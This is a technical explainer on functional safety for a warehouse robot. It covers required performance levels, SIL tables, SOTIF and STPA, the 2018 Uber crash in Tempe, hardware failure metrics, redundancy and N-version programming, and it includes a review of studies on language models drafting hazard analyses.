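ISO 13849-1 replaces the three scales with three two-way choices that determine the required performance level (PLr). The graph of these choices, reproduced in *10 steps to performance level*, is worth working through even for a machine with its own type C standard, because it shows what the level depends on.

S1 stands for slight, normally reversible injury, and S2 for irreversible injury or death. F1 means people are seldom or only briefly in the danger zone, and F2 means they are there often or for long periods. Exposure more than once every 15 minutes counts as F2. P1 means a person can avoid the harm under certain conditions, and P2 means this is scarcely possible.

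| Severity and frequency | P1 | P2 |
|---|---|---|
| S1, F1 | a | b |
| S1, F2 | b | c |
| S2, F1 | c | d |
| S2, F2 | d | e |

The robot could crush someone's chest against a rack, so the severity is S2. People cross its path every few minutes, which is F2. It moves at walking pace and is easy to see and hear, so most people can step aside, which is P1. Together these ratings give a required performance level (PL) of d. Iyenghar (2025), in *Clever Hans in the Loop?*, cites the same result for a driverless transport vehicle from IFA's guide to the standard, by Hauke, Schaefer and colleagues (2019). PL d corresponds to an average frequency of dangerous failure (PFH) between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶ per hour.

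The case for P1 is weaker in a narrow aisle with racks on both sides, or where staff wear ear defenders and walk backwards with pallets. With P2 the level rises to e, and the permitted failure frequency falls by a factor of ten. If the warehouse manager instead reports that people enter the aisles only twice a shift, F1 applies and the level falls to c. The robot is the same in all three cases, and its maker can't control who walks through the aisles, so a maker who sells to many warehouses would be wise to assume the worst plausible one.

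The 2015 edition of the standard added a parameter for the probability that the hazardous event occurs. If that probability is low, the designer may reduce the required level by one. Wieland's *Safety Guidelines Poster 2018* (2018), from a supplier of safety components, omits the parameter because the standard gives no method for justifying it. That seems wise, since the robot's level could otherwise drop from d to c based only on opinion.

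PL d also permits more failures than people might expect. If a robot runs 4,000 hours a year and its stop function has the highest failure rate PL d allows, that function would fail dangerously once in 250 years on average. Across 100 such robots, this would happen once every two and a half years, but the risk graph has no input for fleet size. Many of these failures would injure nobody, because the person would step aside.

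### Tolerable risk and the SIL tables

IEC 61508 allows a more direct calculation. The analyst estimates how often the harm would occur without the safety function, decides what frequency is tolerable, and requires the function to reduce the estimated frequency to that level.

For example, the robot's battery charger might overcharge a battery once in 20 years. If one such event in ten would cause a fatal fire, the unprotected risk is 0.005 deaths a year. If the company tolerates 10⁻⁵ a year, a cut-off function has to reduce the risk by a factor of 500. Its probability of dangerous failure on demand (PFD), the share of cases in which it fails when it has to act, can then be no more than 0.002, which requires SIL 2. If the charger overcharges every two years instead, the PFD must be ten times lower, and the function needs SIL 3.

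PFD suits functions that have to act no more than once a year. PFH is the right measure for functions that have to act more often or work continuously, because a dangerous failure in one of them soon leads to a hazard.

| Level | Low demand: PFD | High demand or continuous: PFH | Corresponding PL |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | b and c |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | d |
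| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | e |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | None |

PL b and c divide the SIL 1 band at 3 × 10⁻⁶, and PL a lies below it, between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴. The two columns of figures are not interchangeable. A stop function that fails once in 200 demands falls in the SIL 2 band for low demand, but if 20 people an hour step in front of the robot, it will fail to stop for someone every ten hours on average. ASILs don't fit into this table. ISO 26262 gives no conversion between ASILs and SILs, although trade literature often equates ASIL D with SIL 3.

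IEC 61508 assigns a SIL to a single safety function, but people often misread it as a grade for the whole machine. If a brochure advertises a "SIL 3 robot", a buyer may conclude that it is safer than a robot rated SIL 2. The brochure misuses the standard, but pointing this out doesn't help the buyer much. A robot can have an excellent stop function and no protection against a hazard its analysts overlooked, such as a load that topples on a ramp.

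Critics also find the scheme circular when a developer calls software "SIL 2" merely because the team followed the SIL 2 process. Defenders usually answer that the rate of unknown software faults cannot be estimated, so the standard sets numerical targets for random hardware failures and prescribes development methods to prevent systematic ones. This division is sensible, but a function's PFH therefore does not include failures caused by its software.

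### Language models that draft hazard analyses

A full analysis can run to hundreds of rows, and researchers have been testing whether language models can draft one. Iyenghar used the free version of ChatGPT to analyse four machines from IFA's guide: a motorised gate, a driverless transport vehicle, a weaving machine and a printing press. Functional-safety experts reviewed the output and sent corrections back as new prompts. For the transport vehicle, the model found about 90% of the hazards that the guide lists, and the work took about 35 minutes, compared with 90 by hand.

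Iyenghar also reports complete agreement with the guide's performance levels after expert feedback. This is weak evidence, because the experts knew the reference answers and repeated the cycle until the output matched. The intermediate answers are more informative. ChatGPT first gave the vehicle PL d, which was correct. After a second prompt about how measures such as better obstacle detection would affect the required level, the model lowered it to c, and the experts had to restore it. Obstacle detection is part of the function that the level applies to, so improving it cannot lower the required level, and the wording of the prompt encouraged the mistake. For the gate, the model also moved from d to c after the same kind of prompt, but there c happened to match the guide.

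Other experiments found larger gaps. Siddique cites work by Charalampidou and colleagues on System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method that examines unsafe control actions, which are commands that would be dangerous in a given situation. Experts had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions that ChatGPT-4 proposed. Siddique also cites Qi and colleagues, who tested four models on HAZOP and found that only 19% to 37% of the scenarios made sense.

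*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) compared models from five vendors on STPA and found that thoroughness varied more than threefold between models. The study's main example links each of 156 potential unsafe commands to a hazard and a safety constraint. The software template creates these links automatically, so they are no evidence that the list of hazards is complete.

In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) report that models were highly accurate when they filled in parts of analyses that engineers had built. In *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025) found weaknesses in both ChatGPT and Gemini when the models worked alone. *Safety analysis in the era of large language models*, which applied ChatGPT to automatic emergency braking, also found unsupervised use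 inadequate, but concluded that a carefully designed collaboration with the model could outperform human experts. These results are compatible if the models are better at extending a sound analysis than at starting one.

Rating the hazards is harder for the models than finding them, at least for cars. Wu and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 test cases from their collection, with three solved examples for each. They scored the ASILs by macro-F1, which weights common and rare levels equally and has a perfect score of 1. The best model, GPT-5.5, scored 0.261. A program with a few fixed rules, such as S3 for any pedestrian, scored 0.171 and beat 5 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt. The most accurate combination got 53% of the ASILs right.

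Prompting the models to reason step by step made the most dangerous kind of error more common. Across all nine models, the share of ASIL A, B and C cases wrongly classified as QM rose from 14.9% to 41.0%. Controllability was a frequent source of mistakes. The models nearly always identified the people at risk, but Wu and colleagues are generous in calling the hazard narratives plausible, since the best score for whether the chain of events fitted the scenario was 0.20 out of 1. In one case, the model omitted that the road ran downhill. All 3,000 cases concern a single malfunction, unwanted drive force, so the scores may not apply to other hazards. They may also not apply to newer models.

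Results for machinery are much better, partly because the task is easier. *Empirical Evaluation of Reasoning LLMs in Machinery Functional Safety Risk Assessment* (2025) tested six models on determining the PLr. When the prompt included the rules of the risk graph, every model got at least 92% of 100 standardised scenarios right. Without the rules, one model fell to 45%. These scenarios state the severity, frequency and possibility of avoidance outright, so the task is little more than reading a table. When an engineer described 100 scenarios in ordinary workplace language, several models scored only 55% to 60% without the rules. Supplying the rules restored most of the accuracy. The graph's three two-way choices also leave less room for error than ISO 26262's scales.

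Expert review is a safeguard, but Siddique warns that it can narrow the search for hazards, because engineers who begin with a model's list tend to check what is on it and spend less time looking for what is missing. Siddique estimates that checking takes 60% to 70% of the effort. Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute, restricts the model's role and adds checkpoints, because the answer to a bare request to "list hazards" is hard to trace and review. Siddique recommends that engineers complete their own analysis before they see any output, and then use the model to look for gaps. This gives up much of the time saving, but it is meant to catch hazards that would otherwise never receive an integrity level.

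## Finding hazards that involve no fault

The warehouse robot can hurt someone even when all its parts work. If a worker sits on the edge of a low rack with both feet off the floor, the scanner's beam passes underneath. Low sun through an open loading door can dazzle the camera that detects overhanging loads. A rule that keeps the robot to the right of the aisle can put people at risk if a spill sends everyone on foot to that side. An FMEA does not list any of these hazards, because none of them involves a failed component.

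ISO 26262 excludes accidents that involve no fault because it covers only malfunctioning behaviour. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, give the example of a driver who stops watching the road because the automated steering seems more capable than it is. They recommended broadening the standard's definition of a hazard, but ISO addressed such cases in ISO 21448 instead.

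### Functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions

ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022) explains that ISO 26262 assumes the intended function is safe and deals with departures from that function. ISO 21448 is used to check that assumption. It applies to vehicle functions that rely on complex sensors and algorithms to assess their surroundings, from emergency braking to full automation. Robot makers are not required to follow it, but little in the method is specific to roads.

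A functional insufficiency can be a gap in the specification or a limit on performance. ISO (2022) gives the examples of a car that cannot handle an uncommon road sign because the specification omits it, and a sensor whose range is too short. Neither does harm until a triggering condition exposes it. Emergency braking software, for example, may mistake a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brake hard on a highway. The inaccurate perception is the insufficiency, and the circumstances that led to the mistake are the triggering condition. For the worker on the rack, the insufficiency is that the scanner covers only one height, and the triggering condition is a person with no feet on the floor.

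Engineers can therefore look for hazards by listing what each sensor cannot detect and asking when that would matter, or by walking through the warehouse and asking how each unusual thing they find would affect the sensors.

Reasonably foreseeable misuse counts too. A driver who switches on a highway function in a city may trigger hazardous behaviour directly. A driver who falls asleep can no longer correct hazardous behaviour but does not cause it, which ISO calls indirect misuse.

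The boundary between functional insufficiencies and ordinary faults is blurred. IEC 61508 counts a mistake in the specification as a cause of systematic failure, and ISO concedes that functional insufficiencies could be interpreted as systematic faults. ISO treats them separately because they need different measures. This is reasonable, because checking code against its specification cannot reveal what the specification leaves out. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) argues that the SOTIF standard's definitions of hazardous behaviour, triggering condition and functional insufficiency are circular. This matters mainly to teams that have to count problems rather than just find them.

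### Shrinking the hazardous areas

The standard sorts scenarios into four areas, according to whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1: a person crosses an open aisle and the robot stops | Area 2: a person sits on a rack edge, above the beam |
| Unknown | Area 4: a situation nobody foresaw, which the robot handles safely | Area 3: no example is possible until someone finds one |

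The aim is to make areas 2 and 3 small enough. According to *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024), developers first analyse the function to judge whether the risk in area 2 is acceptable and, if it is not, modify the function. To protect the worker on the rack, they could add a second scanner at chest height, or restrict the robot to 0.3 m/s in aisles where people pick goods. They then update the specification and repeat the analysis, because the change may cause new problems; a chest-high scanner, for example, might stop the robot at every plastic strip curtain.

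Developers next test the known scenarios, then search for unknown ones through long drives, simulation and varied sites. A hazardous scenario found in the search moves from area 3 (unknown and hazardous) to area 2 (known and hazardous), and a successful redesign moves it to area 1 (known and not hazardous). Monitoring continues in the field after the decision to release the product.

Someone also has to decide when to stop searching for hazards. An acceptance criterion states how much risk is tolerable, such as one accident in a given distance, based on traffic statistics. A validation target is a test result that would support the claim that the product meets the criterion, such as a set number of hours without hazardous behaviour. A warehouse company might accept one collision with a person per 100,000 operating hours because its manual trucks do no better, and then work out how many collision-free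 test hours it needs. The test conditions must also resemble the robot's real work, because even 5,000 hours at night in an empty building would not show how the robot behaves around people who sit on racks.

### STPA on one command

STPA, which Nancy Leveson has developed since 2004, is one way to search systematically for hazards that involve no fault. It treats an accident as a failure of control, whether or not a component has failed. The analyst names the losses to prevent and the hazards that lead to them, then draws a control structure, which is a diagram showing who or what commands each part of the system and what feedback they receive.

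In the robot's control structure, a safety controller sends "stop" and "resume" commands to the drives and receives a signal from the scanner showing whether the field ahead is occupied or clear. Fleet software assigns the jobs, and a worker nearby can press a reset button. The safety controller, the software and the worker each act on a process model, which is a representation of the current situation. The safety controller's model represents the people nearby with a single bit, "occupied" or "clear".

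The analyst then takes each command and asks how it could be unsafe. Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, list four ways: the command is missing, it is wrong for the situation, its timing is wrong, or it lasts for the wrong length of time. For "resume after a protective stop", the results might be:

| Way | Unsafe control action | Possible harm |
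|---|---|---|
| Missing | The robot does not resume after stopping in front of a fire exit | It blocks an evacuation |
| Wrong for the situation | It resumes while someone kneels beside it to free a carton from a wheel | Its rear corner swings into the person as it turns |
| Too early | It resumes the moment one person has passed, with another close behind | It hits the second person |
| Too late | It resumes after ten minutes, when staff have assumed it is parked and begun to unload it | Someone falls, or the load does |
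| Wrong length | The slow start after a stop ends before the robot has left a crowded aisle | It reaches full speed among people |

Finally, the analyst writes loss scenarios, which explain how each unsafe action could happen. In the case of the person kneeling by the wheel, the scanner correctly reports a clear field in front, and the controller resumes after two seconds, as specified. The specification is wrong to treat a clear field as proof that nobody is in danger. In another scenario, a worker presses reset from the far side of a tall load and can't see the colleague on the floor. In a third, the fleet software restarts a whole row of robots after a network outage while staff are walking among them. STPA also covers faults, so the analyst includes scenarios such as a scanner whose output has stuck at "clear".

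These scenarios lead to a requirement that the robot may resume by itself only if its sensors cover all the floor its body will sweep. Otherwise, a person must confirm the restart from a place with a view of every side. But someone who has to do this forty times a shift will soon press the button without looking.

An alert analyst using guide words could have found part of this by asking what happens if the robot releases its brakes too soon. But an analyst who asks that is assuming a malfunction, and would probably have recommended a more reliable brake controller, which would not help the person by the wheel.

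### What STPA finds in practice

*Using STPA in Compliance with ISO 26262 for Developing a Safe Architecture* (2017) recommends using STPA's results as input to the ISO 26262 hazard analysis because they include hazards that involve no component failure. *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse* (2024) uses STPA to search for triggering conditions. The evidence that STPA finds more than older methods is weaker than its popularity suggests.

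The best-controlled comparison is *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015), which randomly divided 21 students into three groups of seven and had them analyse the software of a train door, an anti-lock brake and an aircraft collision warning system. The students identified more distinct software safety requirements with STPA than with FMEA or fault trees. STPA also took them more time, which may account for some of the advantage. The students were beginners, and the experiment counted requirements rather than hazards, so a method could score higher by producing many minor requirements even if another method found the most critical one.

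Sulaman and colleagues, by contrast, got similar results from FMEA and STPA when they applied both to the same forward collision avoidance system for cars. But their FMEA was unusually broad, covering software defects, interface errors and timing as well as broken parts. A narrower one would probably have missed more.

Other comparisons favour STPA. *A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation* rates it above functional hazard analysis, which starts from the ways each function can fail. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner also describe a study of an aircraft wheel brake in which STPA identified hazards that the standard aviation process had omitted, mainly in software, human factors and operations. Leveson, who invented STPA, led that study. Together, the results support using STPA alongside a fault-based method rather than replacing one with the other.

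### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's self-driving division killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a modified Volvo with an operator in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the software did. It detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was more than 100 m away and the car was travelling at about 71 km/h. It never classified her as a pedestrian:

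| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
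| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Each time the software reclassified the pedestrian, it discarded her tracking history and treated her as a new object. It therefore had no record that she had been moving steadily towards the car's lane. Even a correct classification might not have been enough, because the software was not designed to assign the goal of crossing the road to pedestrians away from a crosswalk.

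The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking in an emergency, because the company worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but no alarm sounded during the delay to alert her. By the time it ended, the permitted braking could no longer prevent a collision, and the software was not designed to brake hard just to reduce the severity of one. The car sounded an alert, began to slow gently and hit the woman at 63 km/h.

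Removing the pause alone would have helped little. Uber also capped the rate at which braking could build up at 5 m/s³, so reaching the maximum deceleration of 7 m/s² took 1.4 seconds. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds gives an impact at about 55 km/h even if braking had started at once. With the limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted later, the same calculation gives just under 40 km/h.

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about 6 seconds before the impact and up again about 1 second before it. The NTSB judged that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to respond in time, and named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision. Uber had recently cut the crew from two people to one and rarely checked the videos of its operators. The design was weak because it relied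 on her as its main protection in an emergency, and research on automation consistently finds that people are bad at watching for rare failures.

ISO 26262 did not bind a test fleet, because it covers series-production vehicles, and the first version of ISO 21448 came out only in 2019. Even if ISO 26262 had applied, it would have done little about the classifications, because the car reported no sensor or system failures and the software followed its design. The problems fall under ISO 21448, since the missing goal for people who cross away from a crosswalk was an insufficiency of specification and the unstable classification was a performance insufficiency.

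It is less clear whether ISO 26262 covers Uber's braking delay. An analysis under the standard would have considered late braking for a pedestrian and set a safety goal with a time limit, even if the analysts had trusted the operator to intervene. A strict reader could argue that a deliberate delay is not a malfunction, but Uber would at least have had to justify waiting a full second. ISO 26262 also requires an impact analysis when a company changes an existing system, and Uber had switched off Volvo's emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, that system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 16 km/h in the other three. An inattentive operator is foreseeable misuse, which both standards cover.

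Uber's operators routinely met people crossing in the middle of a block and trained for them with motorised dummies, and its cars had driven that route about 50,000 times. The scenario was in area 2, known and hazardous, but the software was not designed to handle it. Uber later added the missing goal, made the software keep an object's tracking history when its classification changed, and removed the braking delay.

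### Whether the unknown hazards are few

The hazard in the Tempe crash was known, and a team can deal with known hazards by following the method carefully. The main objection to ISO 21448 concerns area 3, because a team cannot count scenarios that nobody has thought of. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) points out that the standard acknowledges gaps in requirements, yet presumes that developers can make their specifications complete enough before deployment. If a long search finds nothing new, few unknown hazards may remain, or the team may have kept looking in the same places.

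One response is to limit where and how the machine operates. After the Tempe crash, Uber restricted testing to a one-mile loop and lowered the top speed from 72 km/h to 40 km/h, which cut the car's kinetic energy at top speed by more than two thirds. Warehouse operators can go further by keeping out children, bicycles and weather. But such limits exclude only the hazards that someone anticipated. Uber's earlier rules excluded highways, heavy rain and snow, but the woman in Tempe was crossing an approved route on a dry night.

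Field monitoring, which ISO added to the standard in 2022, is meant to find the hazards that appear only in service. It works best when near misses reveal these hazards before anyone is hurt and the reports reach the people who write the specification. Uber's operators had plenty of experience with pedestrians in the road, but the software's design did not reflect it.

Developers can also track the rate of surprises, meaning situations that no earlier analysis covered. Suppose a robot fleet meets one every 100 hours. If there are ten kinds, each occurring once in 1,000 hours, fixing five of them halves the rate. If there are 1,000 kinds, each occurring once in 100,000 hours, fixing five lowers it by only 0.5%. A falling rate is evidence that the unknown area is shrinking, and a flat one is a reason not to expand. The rate does not predict how badly the next surprise will injure someone, and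 it is much less useful once the fleet moves to a new site or receives new software.

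## Designing hardware so that its faults are detected or harmless

To check whether the warehouse robot's hardware meets the required integrity level, engineers first divide each component's failure rate into safe and dangerous failures.

### Safe, detected and undetected failures

Failure rates in electronics are so small that engineers often state them in FIT, or failures per billion hours. Suppose an FMEA gives the robot's scanner a total of 1,200 FIT. Of these, 400 are safe, because they make the scanner report an obstacle that isn't there. The other 800 are dangerous, but the scanner's self-tests detect 720 of them and stop the robot. That leaves 80 FIT of dangerous undetected failures, which stay hidden until someone tests the scanner or it fails to detect a person.

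If S, D and U are the rates of safe, dangerous detected and dangerous undetected failures, diagnostic coverage is D/(D + U), here 720/800 or 90%. The safe failure fraction is (S + D)/(S + D + U), here 1,120/1,200 or 93%. It counts detected dangerous failures along with safe ones because the robot stops in both cases. Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety*, counts detected failures only if they force the system into its safe state, or if someone resolves them quickly compared with the time available to respond to the hazard. A daily self-test would detect a blind scanner too late, because the robot could meet hundreds of people first.

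### How tests find faults

In a lockstep processor, two cores execute the same instructions, often with one a few clock cycles behind the other, and a circuit compares their outputs. If a stray particle flips a bit in one core, the outputs differ and the circuit stops the robot. Lockstep does not detect software faults, because both cores run the same program.

Memory error correction stores a few extra bits with each word of data. A common scheme can correct one flipped bit per word and detect two. One particle can disturb several neighbouring cells, so chip designers place the bits of a word far apart. *I Think I Might Be Losing My Faith in SFF*, a blog post from the chip maker Analog Devices, uses a rate of 1,000 FIT per megabit for bit flips. If every flip were dangerous, one unprotected megabit would use up the whole allowance for SIL 2. The post describes 99% coverage as easy to claim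 with error correction and separated bits.

A watchdog is a timer that resets the computer or cuts power to the drives unless the software restarts it at regular intervals. It detects a halted computer but can miss a single task that has stopped running. Plausibility checks compare measurements that ought to agree. For example, as the robot approaches a rack, the distance measured by the scanner should shrink at the speed measured at the wheels. If the scanner's output freezes, this check detects the fault within a few centimetres of travel, but it can't do so while the robot is stationary.

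Some faults, such as a worn brake lining, show up only when the part has to work. Technicians find these with a proof test, a periodic check of the whole function. For the robot, a technician might put a dummy in its path once a year and measure the stopping distance. Proof tests also miss some faults. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024) works through the example of a shutdown system with three pressure transmitters and two valves. If nobody checks the valves for internal leaks, the test misses 15% of their failures. Allowing for imperfect tests throughout the system lowers its calculated risk reduction factor from 717 to 295.

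### The highest level a design can claim

Hardware fault tolerance is the number of dangerous faults a subsystem can have and still do its job. It is 0 for a single scanner and 1 for two scanners that can each stop the robot alone. NTNU's *Concepts and Requirements* explains that a group that needs k of its n channels tolerates n − k faults. Three scanners of which two must detect a person therefore also have a tolerance of 1, but with the third scanner, one false alarm no longer stops the robot.

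IEC 61508 uses fault tolerance and safe failure fraction to cap the SIL a subsystem can claim, however low its calculated failure rate. It distinguishes type A parts, which have well-understood failure modes and good failure data, from more complex type B parts. A relay is usually type A, and anything with a processor is usually type B. These are the limits for type B:

| Safe failure fraction | Fault tolerance 0 | Fault tolerance 1 | Fault tolerance 2 |
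|---|---|---|---|
| Below 60% | Not allowed | SIL 1 | SIL 2 |
| 60% to below 90% | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 |
| 90% to below 99% | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
| 99% or more | SIL 3 | SIL 4 | SIL 4 |

With a safe failure fraction of 93%, one scanner is enough for SIL 2, but at 85% the robot would need two. According to Lundteigen, these limits are needed because a calculation with optimistic failure rates could otherwise justify a design that is too simple.

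### Adding up the stop function

The robot's stop function needs its scanner, safety controller and brakes, and losing any of them disables it. Their dangerous failure rates therefore add up, and Schneider Electric's *Average Frequency of Dangerous Failure [h-1] (PFH)* describes comparing the sum with the limit for the required SIL. With illustrative figures, and counting only failures that do not stop the robot, the sum is:

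| Part | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|
| Scanner | 8 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Safety controller | 2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Brakes and their relays | 5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Whole function | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ |

This PFH falls in the band for SIL 2 and PL d. A hundred robots that each run 4,000 hours a year would have one such failure about every 17 years. The scanner accounts for more than half of the total, so a controller with a tenth of the failure rate would lower the total only to 1.32 × 10⁻⁷. If only the scanner were improved, its rate would have to be below 3 × 10⁻⁸ to bring the total below 10⁻⁷, where SIL 3 begins. The total leaves out software faults and wet floors.

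### The hardware metrics in ISO 26262

ISO 26262 sets three hardware targets for a safety goal. One, the single-point fault metric, is the share of the failure rate that does not directly violate the goal. In a driverless car's brake controller, a fault that causes a braking request to be lost lowers this metric if no safety mechanism catches it.

The latent fault metric concerns hidden faults that do no harm until another fault occurs. For example, if the memory-checking circuit fails, the car still brakes normally, but the next memory fault will go unnoticed. Once the single-point part of the failure rate is removed, the metric is the share of the remaining failure rate that does not come from such hidden faults. The probabilistic metric for random hardware failures (PMHF) is the average rate, per hour of operation, at which hardware failures violate the safety goal.

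| Target | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-point fault metric | At least 90% | At least 97% | At least 99% |
| Latent fault metric | At least 60% | At least 80% | At least 90% |
| PMHF, per hour | Below 10⁻⁷ | Below 10⁻⁷ | Below 10⁻⁸ |

The ASIL B figures are recommendations. If the brake controller has 1,000 FIT in total, ASIL D allows at most 10 FIT of uncaught single-point faults and 99 FIT of latent ones. A controller with 5,000 FIT could have 50 FIT of single-point faults and still meet the 99% single-point target, but that is five times the PMHF limit.

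### Redundancy and common cause

A designer who can't find a good enough part can use two. Suppose the robot has two stop channels, each able to stop it alone and each with 10⁻⁶ undetected dangerous failures per hour. A technician tests both once a year. Suppose also that 5% of these failures disable both channels at once, which IEC 61508 calls the beta factor.

These common-cause failures occur at 5% of 10⁻⁶, or 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. The other failures affect each channel separately, at 0.95 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. Such a fault stays hidden for half a year on average, or 4,380 hours, so the chance that a given channel has failed at any moment is about 0.4%. The robot loses its stop function if the other channel then also fails. Either channel may fail first, so this happens at a rate of 2 × 0.95 × 10⁻⁶ × 0.0042, or about 8 × 10⁻⁹ per hour.

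The total is 5.8 × 10⁻⁸, a 17-fold improvement on a single channel. If the channels had failed independently, the improvement would have been more than 100-fold. The same calculation shows which changes are worth making:

| Case | Common cause (10⁻⁸ per hour) | Independent (10⁻⁸ per hour) | Total (10⁻⁸ per hour) |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 5.0 | 0.8 | 5.8 |
| Test every six months | 5.0 | 0.4 | 5.4 |
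| Common cause reduced to 2% | 2.0 | 0.8 | 2.8 |
| No proof test in 20 years | 5.0 | 15.8 | 20.8 |

Testing the channels twice as often hardly helps, because the common-cause part dominates. It no longer dominates if nobody ever tests them. This is a realistic case, since Analog Devices assumes no proof tests and uses a 20-year mission time in this formula. ISO's *Safety of machinery*, a guide to calculating PFH for machine controls, also includes mission time, diagnostic coverage and common cause.

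*Assessment of Hardware Safety Integrity Requirements* (Lundteigen and Rausand, 2006) observes that common cause failures are often the largest contribution to the failure probability of redundant systems. In the 61508 Association's example, they account for about 90% of the valves' failure probability. Yet the beta factor is usually an estimate. IEC 61508 has a method for deriving it from the design, but the Association finds that people typically use the most conservative value without a proper evaluation.

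Designers can lower the real rate of common-cause failures by giving the channels separate power supplies, positions and manufacturers. Two scanners on one power supply both stop working when it fails, and one forklift can knock two scanners on the same bumper out of alignment.

Duplicating the hardware does not protect against a software fault if both channels run the same program, so the beta factor for such a fault is effectively 100%. IEC 61508 therefore does not relax its software development requirements when a designer doubles the hardware. Two identical channels in a SIL 3 function still need software developed for SIL 3.

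### Writing the software more than once

Separate teams could instead write a different program for each channel from the same specification, an approach called N-version programming. A voter usually picks the majority answer. If three versions each fail independently on one input in 1,000, two or more will fail together on about three inputs in a million.

Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* tested whether different versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. In 1984, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million more inputs and compared their results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

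Six of the versions never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of inputs. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two inputs. If the versions had failed independently at their individual rates, there would have been only about 126 coincident failures.

Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle they form is 180 degrees. About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs, some from different universities. Knight and Leveson suggest that certain parts of a problem may be harder than others, so people working separately make mistakes in the same places.

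Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and three of his former students disputed the result. They argued that the study had used a "casual programming process", too little testing and too small a problem. They said a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults, and cited a UCLA experiment in which identical faults were rare.

In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs had failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. They also pointed out that the critics had counted identical faults, but a voter is defeated by coincident failures, which different faults can also cause. The UCLA papers reported no test of independence. A later NASA study tested it on 20 programs developed by a process close to UCLA's and also rejected independence. One of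 the critics, John Kelly, had worked on that study.

The reply is convincing about independence, but it doesn't show that a better process would leave the number of coincident failures unchanged. Knight and Leveson acknowledged there were no data on this. The programs were also short, at 327 to 1,004 lines.

Writing several versions cut the failure rate about 17-fold, from an average of 0.07% of inputs for a single version to 0.004% for groups of three. If the versions had failed independently, groups of three would have failed on roughly one input in a million. An engineer can therefore use separately written programs to reduce risk, but can't prove the reduction by multiplying their failure rates.

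Butler and Finelli explain in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that experiments cannot establish whether separately written versions of very reliable software fail independently. Independence is a reasonable assumption for the physical failures of computers with separate housings and power supplies, but not for programming errors, which come from human reasoning. An experiment can show that versions fail together, but when coincident failures are rare enough to be acceptable, they are too rare to observe.

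The other main objection to N-version programming used to be its cost. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have begun to experiment with many versions of a program now that language models can write them cheaply. If the same model writes every version, shared mistakes seem at least as likely as they were when the students wrote them.

### Objections to the safe failure fraction

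A designer can raise the safe failure fraction without making the robot safer. A complex part with 100 FIT of safe failures, 300 FIT of dangerous detected failures and 100 FIT of dangerous undetected failures has a fraction of 80%, which permits SIL 1 without redundancy. If the designer adds a fragile component that causes another 500 FIT of false stops, the fraction rises to 90%, which permits SIL 2. The rate of dangerous undetected failures is still 100 FIT, and the robot stops needlessly far more often.

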